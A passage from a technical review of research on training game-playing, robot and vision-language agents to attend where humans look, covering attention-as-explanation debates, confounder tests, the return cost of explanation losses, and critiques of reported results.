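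### What the guide leaves out

People use things that a guide doesn't mark, such as the crosshair in BattleZone. An agent that relied only on the marked regions would have less information than a person does.

A guide can also mark the right object without showing how people use it. The labels for Pong include the opponent. A person might watch the opponent's paddle to guess where the next shot will go, while the agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied used it as a proxy for the ball's height. The label is the same for both uses.

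Defenders can reply that a guide doesn't have to be complete. Banayeeanzade and colleagues need only a player's gaze to stay the same when a confounder changes. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that the agent avoids a particular confounder.

### Whether the match holds during play

Researchers could check premise 2 by asking people to annotate frames from the trained agent's own games and comparing those annotations with the agent's attention maps. Ji and colleagues report no such comparison.

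Evidence from visual question answering, where networks answer questions about photographs, suggests that training on human maps can leave a large mismatch between the regions people marked and those that most affect a network's answers. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two training methods, HINT and SCR, which penalise a network when its answer is more sensitive to unimportant regions than to the ones people marked. When the trained networks answered correctly, the region that affected the answer most was not among the three most relevant ones in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR. The mismatch was even more common in networks trained on the wrong regions, so the human maps had some effect, but a small one.

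HINT and SCR act on gradients, which are hard to control. An explanation loss on attention weights controls the map more directly, and Concept-PPO's attention guider supplies a target for every frame the agent reaches. Concept-PPO's maps may therefore match their targets much better. But those targets come from the guider, which could be wrong on unfamiliar screens.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

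The debate about premise 3 began with networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on recurrent networks, which process words in order, so each word's vector already contains information about neighbouring words when the attention step weighs it.

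Jain and Wallace measured agreement between attention weights and gradients with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order, −1 if all are reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gradients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Two pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The average τ was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Both averages rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing information between words causes the poor agreement.

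They then changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original attention was highest on "waste" and the new attention was highest on "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the network had found signs of the disease, moving attention away from them changed its answer, probably because a few words were decisive.

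Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown that a trained network would produce those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text, and they acknowledge that the attention mechanism might consider them unlikely. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network, the adversary, with the loss

$$L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

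where b is the original network, a is the adversary, ŷ stands for their predictions and α for their attention weights. TVD, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The loss rewards the adversary for making the same predictions with different attention.

They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation and trained it on the same task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a network finds with how often its positive answers are right, so that 1 is perfect:

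| Task | Original network | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Short reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| Long reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

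(The adversaries that supplied weights to the simple network used a larger λ than those in the fourth column.)

The adversarially trained networks matched the original networks' F1 scores with very different attention, so attention doesn't uniquely explain a prediction. But except on the anaemia task, their attention weights were much less useful to the simple network than the original weights. Ordinary training had evidently taught the original networks something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

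The adversary is the more worrying result for supervised maps. An explanation loss works in much the same way with the sign of the attention term reversed, since it pulls attention towards a target while another loss trains the output. If training can push attention far from where it was without changing the predictions, it can presumably also pull attention towards a human guide without changing what the network relies on. The simple-network test is also much less informative here, because patches chosen by people would probably help a simple game-playing network whether or not the original agent used them.

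Concept-PPO has a short path from attention weights to action, which is some reason to trust its maps as explanations, since Jain and Wallace found better results with simple networks. However, its masking module mixes information between patches before the network assigns concepts, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this kind of mixing made attention weights less reliable as explanations in text models.

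Later work has narrowed the dispute without settling it. Wiegreffe and Pinter had tested only tasks with two possible answers, where many combinations of weights can lead to the same output. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that their method failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Game-playing agents usually choose among several actions, so their attention might be harder to change without changing the action, though failing to find alternative weights doesn't prove that none exist.

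*Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) asked 100 people to classify texts with some words highlighted. Highlights based on attention helped about as much as those from two standard explanation methods. But on film reviews, people were right 96.1% of the time with attention highlights and 95.2% with random ones. The experiment measured how useful the highlights were to readers, and a highlight can help a reader even if the network ignored the highlighted word.

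Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights don't directly determine the output, but consider them useful when combined with other information. One of their methods multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero. If the ball's patch has a weight of 0.67 but its value vector is all zeros, the gradient is 0 and so is the product. If the paddle's patch has a weight of 0.24 and a gradient of 0.5, the product is 0.12. This corrects the most obvious way a large weight can mislead, but it doesn't show whether the vector at the paddle's patch contains information from elsewhere.

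### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In games, experimenters can test an interpretation of a map by changing the situation and seeing what happens. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had done this. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was focusing and proposed an explanation of its behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the nine claims about attention maps had been checked.

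Atrey and colleagues' main example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Once there is a tunnel through the wall of bricks, the ball can get behind the wall and destroy many bricks quickly. A saliency map of a trained agent highlighted the area around a tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they used a version of the game in which experimenters can place objects anywhere. They mirrored the bricks, and in another test mirrored the ball and paddle as well. An agent that aims at tunnels in general should produce a mirrored map, but the pattern around the tunnel changed.

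Such changes are easier to interpret than blurring part of the screen, because the result is still a state the game could produce. A mirrored state can still be unfamiliar, though, if the agent usually tunnels on one side.

The original map could still be right, since the bricks around the tunnel may well have influenced the agent in that frame. The mistake was to infer a general strategy from it. The experiment isn't direct evidence against supervised attention, because the agent had no human guide and the maps came from outside the network. But the same method would work on agents with supervised attention.

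### GABRIL and the previous-action indicator

The experiments on GABRIL come closer to testing decisions, although they use imitation learning. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained agents on 15 Atari games, each in a normal version and a confounded version that displays the previous action on the screen. People often repeat an action for several frames, so an agent can predict a recorded player's next move well by copying the displayed action, but it will play poorly because it isn't reacting to the game.

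The comparison includes plain imitation, known as behaviour cloning, and most of the gaze methods described earlier, with ViSaRL in a variant that adds the gaze map to the input as an extra channel. It also includes two new methods. The contrastive method makes one copy of the image with the unimportant regions blurred and another with the important regions blurred, then trains the network to represent the original more like the first copy than the second. OREO, which uses no gaze, groups image features that tend to belong to the same object and randomly drops whole groups during training, so the agent can't depend too much on any one group.

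For each method and game, the researchers trained eight networks and tested each with 100 random seeds. They measured the advantage of method M over behaviour cloning (BC) on game G as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Score}(M,G)-\mathrm{Score}(BC,G)}{\mathrm{Score}(BC,G)}$$

and averaged it over the games:

| Method | Advantage, normal | Advantage, with indicator | Share of normal score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
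| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
| ViSaRL variant | −11.8% | −1.4% | 78% |
| Contrastive | 1.3% | 0.6% | 70% |
| Coverage loss | 1.4% | 0.8% | 70% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 74% |
| Gaze head | 5.2% | 12.8% | 75% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% | 75% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% | 76% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% | 77% |

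The last column, which isn't in the paper, is each method's score with the indicator divided by its score without it, averaged over the 15 games. An agent that ignored the indicator would keep about 100% of its score. Behaviour cloning loses 30% and GABRIL loses 22%, so gaze supervision prevents only about a quarter of the loss. Part of GABRIL's 27.1% advantage is also unrelated to the indicator, since GABRIL scores 13% higher even in the normal games.

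Results vary a lot between games. On Q\*bert, the indicator cut the score of behaviour cloning from 8,646 to 3,597 and that of GABRIL from 9,306 to 5,840. On Demon Attack, GABRIL scored higher than behaviour cloning in both versions, but the indicator still lowered GABRIL's score by 61%. On Road Runner and Up'n Down, the two methods scored almost the same with the indicator. The published tables leave out standard deviations, so small differences on single games may be due to chance.

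The paper's headline figure of 179% compares GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning with the improvements other methods achieved over behaviour cloning, not the scores themselves. It is unclear how the researchers calculated it. With the indicator, GABRIL's improvement is 112% larger than the gaze head's and 51% larger than that of gaze-modulated dropout.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL in simulated driving, where it improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. They trained only one network per method and did not add a confounder, so this result is weaker evidence of why the agent acts as it does.

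### Whether any map would have helped

A better score doesn't prove that the agent looked where people look. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training of their question-answering networks with deliberately useless maps. Their test set had different common answers from the training set, so a network that had memorised the usual answer to each kind of question did badly. This is how accuracy on the test changed:

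| Maps used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted, so that irrelevant regions count | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human maps made no measurable difference. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss only made it harder to memorise the usual answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. They got 48.9% test accuracy without any maps by also training the network to reject every answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the data.

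GABRIL's experiments have no such control, so some of its improvement could come from a similar effect. OREO provides some evidence against this. It does not use gaze and has the same advantage as GABRIL in the normal games, but it keeps only 69% of its score when the indicator appears. Its way of preventing overfitting does not protect against the confounder, so the gaze data may well have a specific effect.

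The missing control is to train GABRIL with each gaze map attached to the wrong frame, or with one fixed map that covers the playing area and leaves out the indicator. If the fixed map worked as well as the real gaze maps, the agents would only have needed to learn which part of the screen to ignore, and detailed gaze data would be unnecessary.

### Tests that would settle whether the map drives the action

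Banayeeanzade and colleagues define a policy as robust if

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t))=P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t'))$$

Here o is the screen image and s is everything that ought to affect the decision. The confounder takes the value t or t′, and "do" means that the experimenter sets these values instead of waiting for them to occur. Experimenters can use this definition directly as a test, which is more informative than comparing game scores.

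In Pong, Concept-PPO's guide leaves out the score at the top of the screen. An experimenter could take a frame from the agent's own play, change only the score and compare the action probabilities. If the probabilities of up, down and stay went from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the total variation distance would be 0.2, and the agent would be using the score even though its guide left it out. For a guide that left out the opponent, the experimenter would move the brown paddle instead. If the network sees several frames at once, the change has to be consistent across all of them. Repeating this on thousands of frames, for agents with ψ = 0 and ψ above 0, would show whether supervision makes agents rely less on unmarked regions.

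Another kind of test changes the map while keeping the screen the same. An experimenter could move attention from the ball to an empty patch, or give every patch the same weight. If the actions stay the same, they don't depend on the map. Wiegreffe and Pinter say of their text tasks that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and this also applies to games.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, ran an override test on an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board. He sorted the trained agent's internal features into 64 clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a new policy that receives only the current concept's ID number. In 500 board positions, he replaced the concept with each of five alternatives. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. In some positions it rarely changed, perhaps because few moves were available.

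The test confirms that the concepts drive the moves, but the design almost guaranteed this because the policy receives nothing else. The 69.4% therefore mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. The same result would be more informative for an agent whose map is only one of several influences on the action.

Pravetz also replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active. Doing this for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Doing it for another concept, active in only 15.4% of positions, reduced the win rate to 51.8%. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which is a reason for caution with Concept-PPO's overlays too.

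Prism's concepts drive the action, but they are not human-like. No person labelled them, and nobody knows what the important one means in human terms. A supervised map could look human-like without driving the action, so an agent that uses one would need to pass two kinds of test. Overriding the map shows whether it affects the action, and altering unmarked parts of the game shows whether information from those parts also affects it.

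### Same object, opposite moves

An agent that passed every test could still act quite unlike a person. Two Pong players can both watch the ball while one moves up and the other moves down. Towers and colleagues trained one Ms. Pacman agent to survive and another to lose its lives quickly. The second has as much reason to watch the ghosts as the first, so a guide that marks the ghosts would suit both.

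Prism's failure on Breakout shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on information a map leaves out. Pravetz applied Prism's clustering method to an agent that earned 15.1 points per life. The new policy, which saw only the concept number, earned 0.3, the same as random play. He explains that frames with similar features can require opposite moves, depending on which way the ball is travelling, so the correct concept was not enough to choose the correct action.

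In imitation learning, the main loss rewards choosing the same action as a person, so human-like moves may come from that loss rather than from the attention map. A reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for human-like moves only when they also score well. Researchers could measure the similarity by showing a trained agent frames from Atari-HEAD and counting how often it picks the recorded player's action. They could run the same test on agents trained with and without the explanation loss, although a move that differs from the player's is not necessarily worse.

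## What the cost to return is and how to measure it

To find out what supervision costs, researchers have to train the same agent with and without the explanation loss. If J(ψ) is the average return after training with explanation weight ψ, the cost to return is

$$C(\psi) = J(0) - J(\psi)$$

which is negative if supervision helps. Both agents must have the same network, the same reward and the same number of training steps. In imitation learning they can also learn from the same recorded frames. In reinforcement learning, the fair rule is to allow both the same number of frames from the same game.

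### Changing nothing but ψ

Concept-PPO has a different network from ordinary PPO as well as an extra loss, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the cost of supervision. As an invented example, suppose that ordinary PPO averages 18 points in Pong, and that Concept-PPO's network averages 15 with ψ = 0 and 17 with ψ = 1. Changing the network lowers the score by three points, and supervision raises it by two. Comparing only Concept-PPO with ordinary PPO would show a one-point drop and wrongly suggest that supervision caused it.

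Chance also affects the measured drop in return, because training runs that differ only in their random numbers can end with very different returns. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 300 points, and researchers train five agents at each ψ, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 300 × √(2/5), or about 190 points. A measured drop of 200 points could then easily be due to chance. Trying several values of ψ and reporting the best one on the same games also biases the result, making supervision look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing ψ on some games and measuring the drop on others.

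### Early, late and on altered games

Suppose that the unsupervised agent averages 20 points after one million frames and the supervised one 60, and that after ten million frames they average 300 and 280. The cost of supervision is −40 points at one million frames and 20 at ten million. A study that stopped at one million frames would report only the benefit. The early figure matters most to someone who can't train for long. The cost at convergence, when scores have stopped improving, is the return lost to supervision in the long run.

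The cost to return can also differ on altered versions of the game. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Breakout with four algorithms and used saliency maps to measure how much of each agent's attention went to each object. PPO and QR-DQN, a relative of DQN, both reached about 400 points, but the bricks received about 60% of QR-DQN's attention and about 20% of PPO's. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, QR-DQN lost nearly its whole score at some stages of training, while PPO's score hardly changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which the agents largely ignored, had no measurable effect on either agent's score.

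Beylier and colleagues express such a change as a fraction of the original score, which can mislead on its own. An agent that drops from 400 points to 150 loses a larger share than one that drops from 100 to 50, yet it still plays the altered game better. The cost on altered games should therefore be the return at ψ = 0 minus the return at a higher ψ, both measured on the altered game.

No score includes the human labour of annotation. For *GazeAct*, which uses imitation learning, Pani and colleagues recorded 12,000 demonstrations by 20 operators, at about 30 seconds each, for a total of 100 hours. The operators had to demonstrate the tasks anyway, so the extra labour was mainly calibrating the eye tracker and the cameras. Concept labels for a reinforcement learning agent don't come from work that was needed anyway, so all of the labelling is extra labour. A fair test would compare annotation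 with other uses of the same hours, such as recording more demonstrations or designing a better reward function.

### A toy model

A model with a single number shows how the explanation loss and the return pull against each other. Let w be the share of attention on the patch that the human guide marks. Suppose the agent plays best at w = 0.6, perhaps because it needs the other 0.4 for an object the guide left out:

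$$R(w) = 1-(w-0.6)^2, \qquad L_{expl}(w) = (1-w)^2$$

Training maximises R − ψL_expl. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2(w-0.6) + 2\psi(1-w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.6+\psi}{1+\psi}$$

and the lost return is

$$C(\psi) = (w-0.6)^2 = \left(\frac{0.4\,\psi}{1+\psi}\right)^2$$

| ψ | Attention on the marked patch | Lost return | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.160 |
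| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.001 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.132 | 0.001 |

A little supervision barely lowers the return here because the return is flat near its peak. Raising ψ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the explanation loss by 0.028 and lowers the return by about 0.001. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the explanation loss by 0.039 and lowers the return by 0.092, around 50 times as much for each unit of reduction in explanation loss.

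The lost return also depends on where the unsupervised agent would have looked. If the best value of w were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the loss could not exceed 0.01, however large ψ became.

The model assumes that attention affects the return. If the map didn't influence the action, R would be the same for every w, and the cost would be zero at any ψ. A cost of zero can therefore mean either that the guide suits the agent or that the map doesn't affect the agent's actions. Distinguishing the two requires overriding the map to see whether the actions change, because the return is the same in both cases.

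### Where an improvement can come from

No value of ψ in the toy model gives a return above 1. Supervision can't raise the highest return a real agent could reach either, because a penalty doesn't enlarge the set of policies that the network can represent. It only changes which of them training produces. If training at ψ = 0 found the policy with the highest return, supervision could not improve on it in the same game.

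Real training often falls short of that policy, so supervision can help. For example, it can speed up learning by marking the ball before the agent has scored enough points to discover that the ball matters. This advantage might disappear with unlimited training.

Supervision can also help an agent escape a poor solution. Suppose the toy model's return had a second, lower peak of 0.7 at w = 0.1, fell slightly until w = 0.3 and then rose to the main peak at 0.6. An agent that starts at w = 0 and always moves uphill stops at the lower peak. With ψ = 0.5, the penalty pushes w upwards with a force of 1 − w, which is at least 0.7 up to w = 0.3. If the return never falls more steeply than that, the agent crosses the dip and settles at w = 0.73, where the return is 0.98. The measured cost is 0.70 − 0.98 = −0.28, although the agent is still 0.02 below the best possible return. Lowering ψ to zero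 late in training would recover the 0.02.

The discounted return that agents maximise in training also isn't quite the game score. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Sihang Guo and colleagues found that PPO agents trained with a discount factor γ of 0.9 scored 15% higher in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man than agents trained with the usual 0.99. They suggest that a shorter horizon keeps an agent's attention on urgent threats. Human guidance might have a similar effect.

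The remaining possibility is that the guide improves generalisation. A guide that leaves out a confounder can lower the return in the training game, where the confounder was useful, but raise it in an altered game. In imitation learning, every trial in which the agent acts for itself tests generalisation, so the limit on the training return is a poor indicator of how well the agent does.

### Return against human match

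Values of ψ aren't comparable between loss formulas, so researchers train agents at several values of ψ and plot their return against how closely their attention matches the human annotations, with one point per value. The graph shows how much return is lost for a given improvement in the match, whichever loss produced it.

In the toy model, the points lie on the curve

$$\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{L_{expl}} = 0.4$$

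and ψ is the slope at each point. At ψ = 1, reducing the explanation loss a little further costs an equal amount of return. At ψ = 10, it costs ten times as much. For real agents the curve may rise before it falls, if mild supervision speeds up learning and strong supervision gets in the way.

Researchers should measure the match against people's own annotations, not the guider's output. The choice of frames also matters. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how Atari players sample the screen, compares its agent's gaze with that of the Atari-HEAD players. The researchers used predicted human gaze for the agent's frames. After cutting the human games to the agent's average length, they found systematic differences in gaze. Without the cut, the human average would include late stages that the agent never reached.

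### Whether good agents look where people look

In the toy model, supervision reduces return only slightly if the agent's best attention is already close to the guide. Guo and colleagues measured how close PPO agents come without supervision on six Atari games by correlating the agents' perturbation-based saliency maps with predicted human gaze on 100 frames per game. The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after.

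Score and similarity rose together during training. Their correlation across checkpoints averaged 0.81 in five games; in the sixth, Montezuma's Revenge, the agents never scored. Any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated, so this is weaker evidence of a link than 0.81 suggests. Comparing finished agents avoids this problem. Across 24 models trained with several algorithms, the correlation averaged 0.63, ranging from 0.30 in Frostbite, which could be due to chance, to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

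Better agents tend to attend more like people, but they don't converge on human attention. The saliency maps of agents trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other but only 0.32 with the human maps. Errors in the gaze predictor explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

Human-like attention doesn't guarantee a good move either. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention maps were more human-like just before the agents lost a life than in ordinary play. In one frame, the agent attended to Pac-Man and the nearby ghost much as a person would, then ran into the ghost.

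These results don't show that making an agent's attention more human-like would raise its score. Playing well may itself make the agent's attention more human-like, because an agent that hits the ball reliably has to use the ball's position. Guo and colleagues suggest guiding agents towards human-attended regions early in training, without penalising attention elsewhere, because people attend to fewer regions than agents do. The usual losses can't do this with softmax attention, and the coverage loss isn't really one-sided, because the attention weights sum to one and raising them in some regions lowers them in others.

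What an agent should look at also depends on its reward. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on two variants of Pong with a second ball. In one, the second ball didn't affect the score. In the other, the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost a point for missing it. Both variants showed the same balls and paddles, but the agents attended mostly to the original ball when the second didn't affect the score, and mostly to the second ball when it did. The variants also differed in that the second ball passed through the opponent's paddle in the one that rewarded hitting it. A guide made for ordinary Pong would mark only the original ball, which could hold back an agent that earns points from the second.

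The agents trained with the worthless ball never completely stopped attending to it. When the researchers gave 20 agents 100 trials each in which they could reach only one of the two balls, the agents sometimes went for the worthless one. Training on reward alone had left them with this useless habit, and a guide that omits the worthless ball might remove it and so increase return, though nobody has tried this.

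### A controlled test with robots

*GazeAct* comes closest to a proper measurement of cost, though its agents learn by imitation and control robot arms. Pani and colleagues trained a large pretrained policy for 40,000 steps on the same demonstrations, with and without the KL loss on its attention weights. They gave each trained policy 100 attempts at each task, half in familiar scenes and half in scenes with moved objects, changed appearances or new distractors. On six tasks they also varied ψ and the source of the target map:

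| Target for the attention | Average success | Cost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 0) | 59.5% | 0 |
| Real gaze, ψ = 0.001 | 73.5% | −14.0 |
| Real gaze, ψ = 0.01 | 58.0% | 1.5 |
| Real gaze, ψ = 10 | 38.0% | 21.5 |
| Estimated saliency | 67.2% | −7.7 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% | 4.0 |
| All patches equally | 49.5% | 10.0 |

The best setting, ψ = 0.001, beat the unsupervised policy on all six tasks, and the strongest penalty did worse than that policy on all six. Raising ψ to 0.01 eliminated the average gain, so an experimenter who had tried only that value would have concluded that gaze makes almost no difference. The researchers tried nothing below 0.001, so a smaller weight might have worked better.

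Spreading attention evenly made the policy worse, as did concentrating it on the centre, so supervising attention does not help with every target. In the photograph experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, by contrast, random maps worked as well as human ones. Changing the target changed the robot's success rate by up to 24 points, which suggests that the supervised attention affects what the robot does.

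The estimated maps raised success by 7.7 points, so more than half of the gain didn't require the operators' own gaze. The estimator comes from research on predicting gaze in first-person video, so it was presumably trained on other people's gaze. Using estimated maps to supervise an agent in a game would save most of the labour. Like the GABRIL experiments, the comparison lacks a control with real gaze attached to the wrong frames. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) shapes attention using differences in return, without human gaze, so it could serve as another control in reinforcement learning to show whether human knowledge adds anything.

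Some of the real-gaze targets were also centred on the image. The operator saw one camera view at a time, and software transferred the gaze point to the others. In measurements on five tasks, the transfer worked for 71% of the right wrist camera's targets and 79% of the left's. When it failed, the program used a central map instead. Since central targets alone lowered success, more reliable transfer might increase the benefit of gaze.

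Using gaze with ψ = 0.001 raised average success across all 18 tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved. The average gain was 14 points on the six tasks used to compare values of ψ and 8.8 points on the other twelve. The 8.8-point gain is probably the better estimate for a new task, since the best ψ may suit the six partly by chance. The published confidence intervals account for variation across 100 attempts by a trained policy, but not for variation between training runs, and Pani and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

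Gaze supervision raised the success rate by 11 points in familiar scenes and 10 in altered ones. The unsupervised policy kept 72% of its success rate in altered scenes, and the supervised one kept 75%. Supervision therefore made the robots more successful in general, but only slightly less sensitive to changes in the scene.

Pani and colleagues report the cost to return but not how closely attention matched human gaze at each ψ, so their experiment doesn't show how return changes with that match. They include example heatmaps in which supervised attention concentrates on the relevant objects. Without measurements of the match, we can't tell whether the policy at ψ = 10 failed because its attention matched human gaze too closely or because the penalty disrupted training in some other way.

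### When a closer match comes with lower accuracy

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report both sides of the trade-off for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, they tracked the eyes of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. They then trained a model to write out its reasoning with the image coordinates that each step refers to. The gaze data entered training through the example texts that the model learned to imitate, not through an explanation loss on attention weights.

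They measured the match in bits, by how much more probable people's fixations are under a map built around the model's coordinates than under a uniform map. One bit means twice as probable. Comparing one half of the human data with the other gave 1.97 bits. The measure covers only the coordinates the model writes down, not its internal attention.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Gaze match, in bits | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze match after reinforcement learning |
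|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Written without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Raw gaze and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, with gaze from other images | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Gaze as an optional hint | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Training on raw gaze doubled the match and lowered accuracy by 5.3 points compared with the original model. The model trained on examples written without gaze is a better baseline for the accuracy loss from gaze, because it also had extra training, which the original model lacked. Compared with that model, the loss is 14 points. This loss isn't due to gaze alone, because the raw-gaze examples contained transcripts of people thinking aloud, while another AI model wrote the reasoning in the other examples.

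The cleanest comparison is between examples written without gaze and examples whose writer could consult or ignore the fixations. The same model wrote both under nearly the same instructions. The optional hint improved the match by 0.13 bits and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Requiring a step for every fixation gave a closer match but lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. Sarch and colleagues found that this model often re-examined places it had already checked and could get caught in loops. People return to a place partly because their memory is limited, and the model doesn't share that limit.

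Replacing the correct fixations with those from other images removed nearly all of the match to human gaze but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 55.8% compared with 55.9%. The loss of accuracy in that condition evidently came from the form of the examples, which required a step for each fixation, rather than from looking where people look.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models mainly for correct answers and gave no reward for matching gaze. The model trained without gaze still became more human-like, much as the Atari agents did, with its gaze match rising from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. The performance loss from requiring a step for every fixation fell from 8.3 points to 3.5, so most of the initial loss was temporary. The gaze match of the model with this requirement stayed about the same.

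## Returns reported for game-playing agents

Concept-PPO outscored ordinary PPO in five of the six Atari games that Ji and colleagues tried. They trained both agents for 5 million time-steps and then ran five test episodes of each game:

| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO | Change | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.60 ± 0.49 | 20.20 ± 0.75 | −2% | −0.4 | 0.45 |
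| Seaquest | 438 ± 10 | 770 ± 18 | +76% | 332 | 10 |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 ± 24 | 1,232 ± 39 | +18% | 192 | 23 |
| Enduro | 218 ± 83 | 336 ± 90 | +54% | 118 | 61 |
| Assault | 2,852 ± 886 | 3,415 ± 1,167 | +20% | 563 | 733 |
| BattleZone | 17,000 ± 5,357 | 28,200 ± 5,004 | +66% | 11,200 | 3,665 |

The last three columns are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper itself. The average gain across the five games where returns improved is 47%. Ji and colleagues report 20%, which matches only the gains in Space Invaders and Assault.

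The paper doesn't define the figures after the ± signs. For Pong they match the standard deviation over five episodes, since returns of 21, 21, 21, 20 and 20 give exactly 20.60 ± 0.49. If the other figures are also standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, over n = 5 episodes, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n-1}}$$

With so few episodes, a difference has to be at least about 2.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The gains in Seaquest, Space Invaders and BattleZone are large enough. The gain in Enduro is slightly too small, and the one in Assault is smaller than its own standard error. Ji and colleagues describe all five as significant.

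This calculation accounts only for chance variation between episodes, not between training runs. Ji and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each agent. If they trained each one once, every comparison in the table is between two individual networks. The small spread in Seaquest suggests that each trained agent played almost the same game every time, so five episodes provide little more information than one. Another training run could have produced an agent that played differently and got a different score.

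The scores also come from early in training. Saran and colleagues list published DQN scores of 5,861 for Seaquest, 1,692 for Space Invaders and 729 for Enduro, after 200 million samples per game. The evaluation methods differ, but Concept-PPO's 770 points in Seaquest are far below what a trained agent can reach. The table doesn't show whether Concept-PPO would keep its lead with more training.

### What changed besides the loss

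The two agents in the table have different networks. Ordinary PPO used a convolutional network followed by one linear layer for the action and another for the state value, without the self-attention and concept vectors of Concept-PPO's actor. Concept-PPO's image encoder, as described, takes full-size colour frames. The paper doesn't specify the ordinary agent's input, but if it was the usual shrunken greyscale frames, Concept-PPO also received more detailed images.

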